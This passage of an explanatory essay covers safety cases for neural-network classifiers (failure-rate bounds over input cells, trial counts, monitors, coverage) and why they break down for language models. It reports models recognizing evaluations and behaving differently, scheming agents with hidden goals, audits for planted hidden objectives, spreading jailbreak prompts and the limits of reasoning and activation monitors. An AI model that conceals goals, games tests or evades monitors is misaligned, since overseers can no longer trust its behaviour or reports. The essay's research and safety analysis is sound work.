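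The paper's confidence limits may also be wrong. For the Siemens data, it reports a failure rate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5 percent upper limit of 0.004899. The paper's formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the failure rate, which gives about 0.0088. The printed limit is correct only if the variance column contains standard deviations.

### One unexamined cell

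With more input dimensions, the number of cells grows exponentially and nobody can test them all. Zhao, Huang and colleagues suggest testing the most probable cells until they cover, say, 99 percent of the profile. The rest can then receive either the worst possible failure rate, 1, or an average based on the tested cells. Suppose there are three cells, and nobody has examined the third:

| Cell | Share of inputs in use | Failure rate | Contribution |
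|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.001 | 0.00029 |
| C (unexamined) | 0.01 | at most 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.01036 |

Cell C receives one input in a hundred but contributes 97 percent of the bound. A proof that A and B never fail would lower the bound only from 0.01036 to 0.01. If C is instead assigned the average failure rate of A and B, the bound is 0.00036, or about 1/28 of the cautious figure. The choice of rate for C therefore affects the bound far more than any measurement in A or B, and it depends on whether someone can justify treating C like the others.

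A formal proof can replace random testing within a cell. If the proof covers a share s of the cell, the failure rate there is at most 1 − s, provided the proven label is correct. The suggestion in both papers to use s itself as the bound is wrong, because the bound would then rise as the proof covered more of the cell. In two dimensions, a proven square nine-tenths as wide as its cell covers 81 percent of it. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a box nine-tenths as wide as the cell in every direction covers only about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of it, so the bound on the failure rate is almost exactly 1.

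Dong and colleagues avoid counting empty cells by sampling neighborhoods around collected images and taking a weighted average of their failure rates. This adds a seventh assumption, that the choice of neighborhoods is the main source of uncertainty. The average leaves out inputs far from every collected image, which amounts to assuming that the classifier does equally well there.

They applied this version to the simulated underwater vehicle and to a real wheeled robot that recognizes traffic signs. Training against attacks made the underwater classifier more reliable by this measure. The same training lowered the wheeled robot's average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the estimates showed that such a loss could outweigh the gain in robustness.

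### Three million trials

Trials in realistic conditions provide evidence that doesn't depend on cells. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

If all n trials succeed, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. A thousand successes support a rate below 0.3 percent, but showing that the rate is below one in a million requires about three million trials, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

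The trials must be independent draws from the operational profile, and someone must be able to recognize a failure. Trials in good weather don't support a claim about snow, however many there are. The system must also stay the same, so if the developer retrains the network, they must start counting trials again unless they can argue that the old results still apply.

Local certificates can reduce the labeling work. Suppose they establish that the classifier makes no errors on 99 percent of inputs. To keep the overall failure rate to one in a million, the classifier can fail on at most one in 10,000 of the remaining inputs. Showing this takes about 30,000 failure-free trials on those inputs. The team still has to collect about three million inputs to find them, but only has to label 30,000. The saving disappears if true labels vary inside the certified neighborhoods, since one such error per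 million inputs would already reach the overall limit.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues combine trials with earlier evidence through conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states a partial belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. The method then finds the least favorable probability distribution that fits this belief. Before any trials, that distribution includes a 10 percent chance that the system always fails, so the probability of passing the next 1,000 trials could be as low as 81 percent. After 10,000 trials without a failure, this lower bound rises to 90 percent. The initial belief could come from robustness proofs, but the result then depends on whether the assessor's confidence in those proofs is justified.

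### Safe regions, aviation and monitors

In *Verification of the learned model*, part of the University of York's practical guidance on assuring autonomous systems, Grese and Pasareanu recommend verifying areas larger than the neighborhoods of single examples. An algorithm groups the training data into clusters whose members all have the same label. A verifier then finds a radius around each cluster's center within which the network gives only that label, producing a set of "safe regions".

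The guidance also describes a weaker property that may be easier to prove. If a network classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast, a verifier can show that small changes to the inputs for a particular fast driver never produce the label "slow", which would be the worst mistake. The label might still be "medium".

Grese and Pasareanu suggest using safe regions as guards during operation. The guard checks whether each new input lies in one of the verified regions, and a safety controller can act more cautiously when an input lies outside them. This handles unfamiliar inputs without extending any certificate to them. The system's usefulness then depends on how many real inputs the regions contain, and the guidance gives no figures for this.

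*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, tests formal methods on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. The properties it examines include stability under small input changes and monotonicity, meaning that the estimated life should not rise when signs of damage increase. The monotonicity requirement comes from knowledge of how bearings wear, so it applies even where there are no labeled examples, but such a rule is seldom available for image classifiers.

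Formal safety rules for machine learning are only starting to appear. Dong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing safety standards could not be applied to systems with trained components. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. It covers machine learning that assists people or works with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

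Monitors check whether assumptions made before deployment still hold during operation. The safety argument of Zhao, Banks and colleagues includes a separate goal for checking, during operation, that the real environment matches the one assumed in the proofs. Dong and colleagues suggest tracking the operational profile with software that detects sudden changes, and recalculating the cells if the classes in new labeled data lie closer together than expected.

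Another design pairs the main classifier with a simpler one that engineers can verify, and switches to the simpler one when the main classifier has low confidence. This works only if confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs, which is not guaranteed for ReLU networks. As the attacks on detectors showed, a monitor that missed 5 percent of errors in testing may miss far more in use. Engineers therefore cannot simply enter its test result into a fault tree as a fixed probability.

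### The dispute over structural coverage

Standards for ordinary aircraft software require tests that exercise the program's structure. For the most critical code, the tests must cover every statement and show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome. If no test reaches part of the code, this suggests that a test is missing or that the code serves no requirement.

Critics object that these measures provide little information about a neural network. A network carries out nearly the same operations on every input, so a single test usually executes all of its code. Researchers therefore proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test switches on. In the two-unit network max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1), the single test x = 3 switches on both units and achieves 100 percent neuron coverage. Adding the test x = −1 covers each unit both on and off,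 but neither test falls between 0 and 1, where only the first unit is on. Requiring a test for every activation pattern would fix this, but networks of realistic size have far too many patterns.

Experimental evidence also counts against neuron coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests designed to increase coverage and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs.

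Defenders reply that coverage is still useful for guiding a search. Zhao, Banks and colleagues list coverage-guided testing alongside formal verification as one of the two main ways to gather evidence about a network, and Dong and colleagues describe newer versions that favor realistic inputs. But Dong and colleagues distinguish finding as many errors as possible from estimating how often errors will occur. A search that finds 50 errors in 1,000 generated images doesn't imply a 5 percent failure rate, because the images were generated to expose errors. Coverage can help developers find defects, but a coverage percentage can't be used in the sum over cells.

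### Why the argument breaks down for language models

Safety cases are now also commonly proposed for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that these models are safety-critical in some uses, because a failure could kill people or cause serious damage. But the sum over cells doesn't carry over to them, for several reasons.

The first step requires cells in which the correct answer stays the same. No agreed distance between texts guarantees this, because a small edit can reverse the meaning and two long texts with no sentence in common can express the same request.

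The weights have to come from an operational profile. A developer can estimate one from past conversations, but customers connect the same model to new tools and give it new kinds of work. A profile based on short questions provides little information about the inputs to an agent that edits software for several hours.

Users also adapt to the model. Suppose one prompt in ten million triggers a dangerous answer. Three million random trials would have about a 74 percent chance of finding no dangerous answers, in which case the 3/n rule would correctly support a failure rate below one in a million for prompts sampled the same way. If someone then publishes a prompt that works, thousands of people can use it the same day. The failure rate rises although the model hasn't changed, and the earlier bound no longer applies because the trials sampled prompts from users who didn't know this one.

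Even counting failures is difficult. An image of a digit has a correct label, but evaluators may disagree about whether a long answer or a series of actions is a failure, and a model that conceals what it is doing can mislead them.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that frontier developers don't currently supply safety cases for companies building on their models to include in their own. They consider a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The risk they examine is scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues goals of its own. The robot maker would benefit from having a safety case for the model itself.

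Regulators ask for reasons instead of a calculated failure rate. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must justify in writing why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They could use explanations of the model's internal workings as one source of evidence.

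### What developers claim for interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal activity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that interpretability techniques could help researchers construct safety cases "if thorough enough". An interpretability team at Google DeepMind has since moved away from thoroughness as its immediate goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems where it could measure progress.

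Anthropic's team made a similar change. For years, it mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better.

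Lindsey also explains that the work has become urgent because developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out, and newer models can do more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already uses monitors based on models' internal activity in its products, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

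*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one of the translation tools, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two copies of the language model. The first turns a list of internal activations into a text description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that text. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods.

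Findings about a model's internal activity can change how evaluators interpret a behavioral test. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an important example. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, the model's rate of misaligned behavior in one evaluation rose from zero to 8 percent. The original score was accurate for a model that recognized the test, but it was poor evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use.

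### For and against partial explanations

Partial explanations are useful because a single confirmed discovery of a hidden goal is enough to stop a release, even if the rest of the model remains unexplained. To test whether investigators could find such a goal, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither the model's weights nor its training data, failed.

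A clean audit provides some evidence that a model has no hidden objective, and the strength of that evidence depends on the audit's detection rate. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit would detect it three times out of four and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.7 percent. If the audit would detect a hidden objective only one time in five, the chance falls only to 8.2 percent. Experiments can measure the detection rate for deliberately planted objectives, but applying that rate to objectives that arise during ordinary training requires assuming that the two rates are similar.

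Partial explanations also have an advantage over certificates collected around training examples. A monitor can read the model's internal activity on the new input, so no one has to extend an old explanation to it. But the reading may not be accurate, since developers calibrated and tested the monitor on other inputs.

One argument against relying on these tools is that a description could help the second model reconstruct the activations and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training method doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. They found that descriptions became more informative on average during training, but the description a safety case depends on could still be wrong.

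Some researchers are more hopeful about fully explaining networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that earlier work misread the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts within single neurons. In an image network with ordinary design improvements, he finds 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the older network that shaped the field's views. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could study networks directly instead of training a second model to separate the concepts. A safety case would still need evidence that a neuron's apparent meaning, inferred from examples that activate it, holds for untested inputs.

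Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is true enough for its purpose. Their method requires a safety case to list such simplifications and argue that each is true enough for the decision at hand. An explanation that omits most of a model's activity might be true enough for deciding to investigate an odd answer but not for deciding to let the model run unsupervised.

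Barrett and colleagues also worry that AI-written safety documents can seem coherent even when no one understands the system. They propose that the person who approves a deployment should show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests for these abilities but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.
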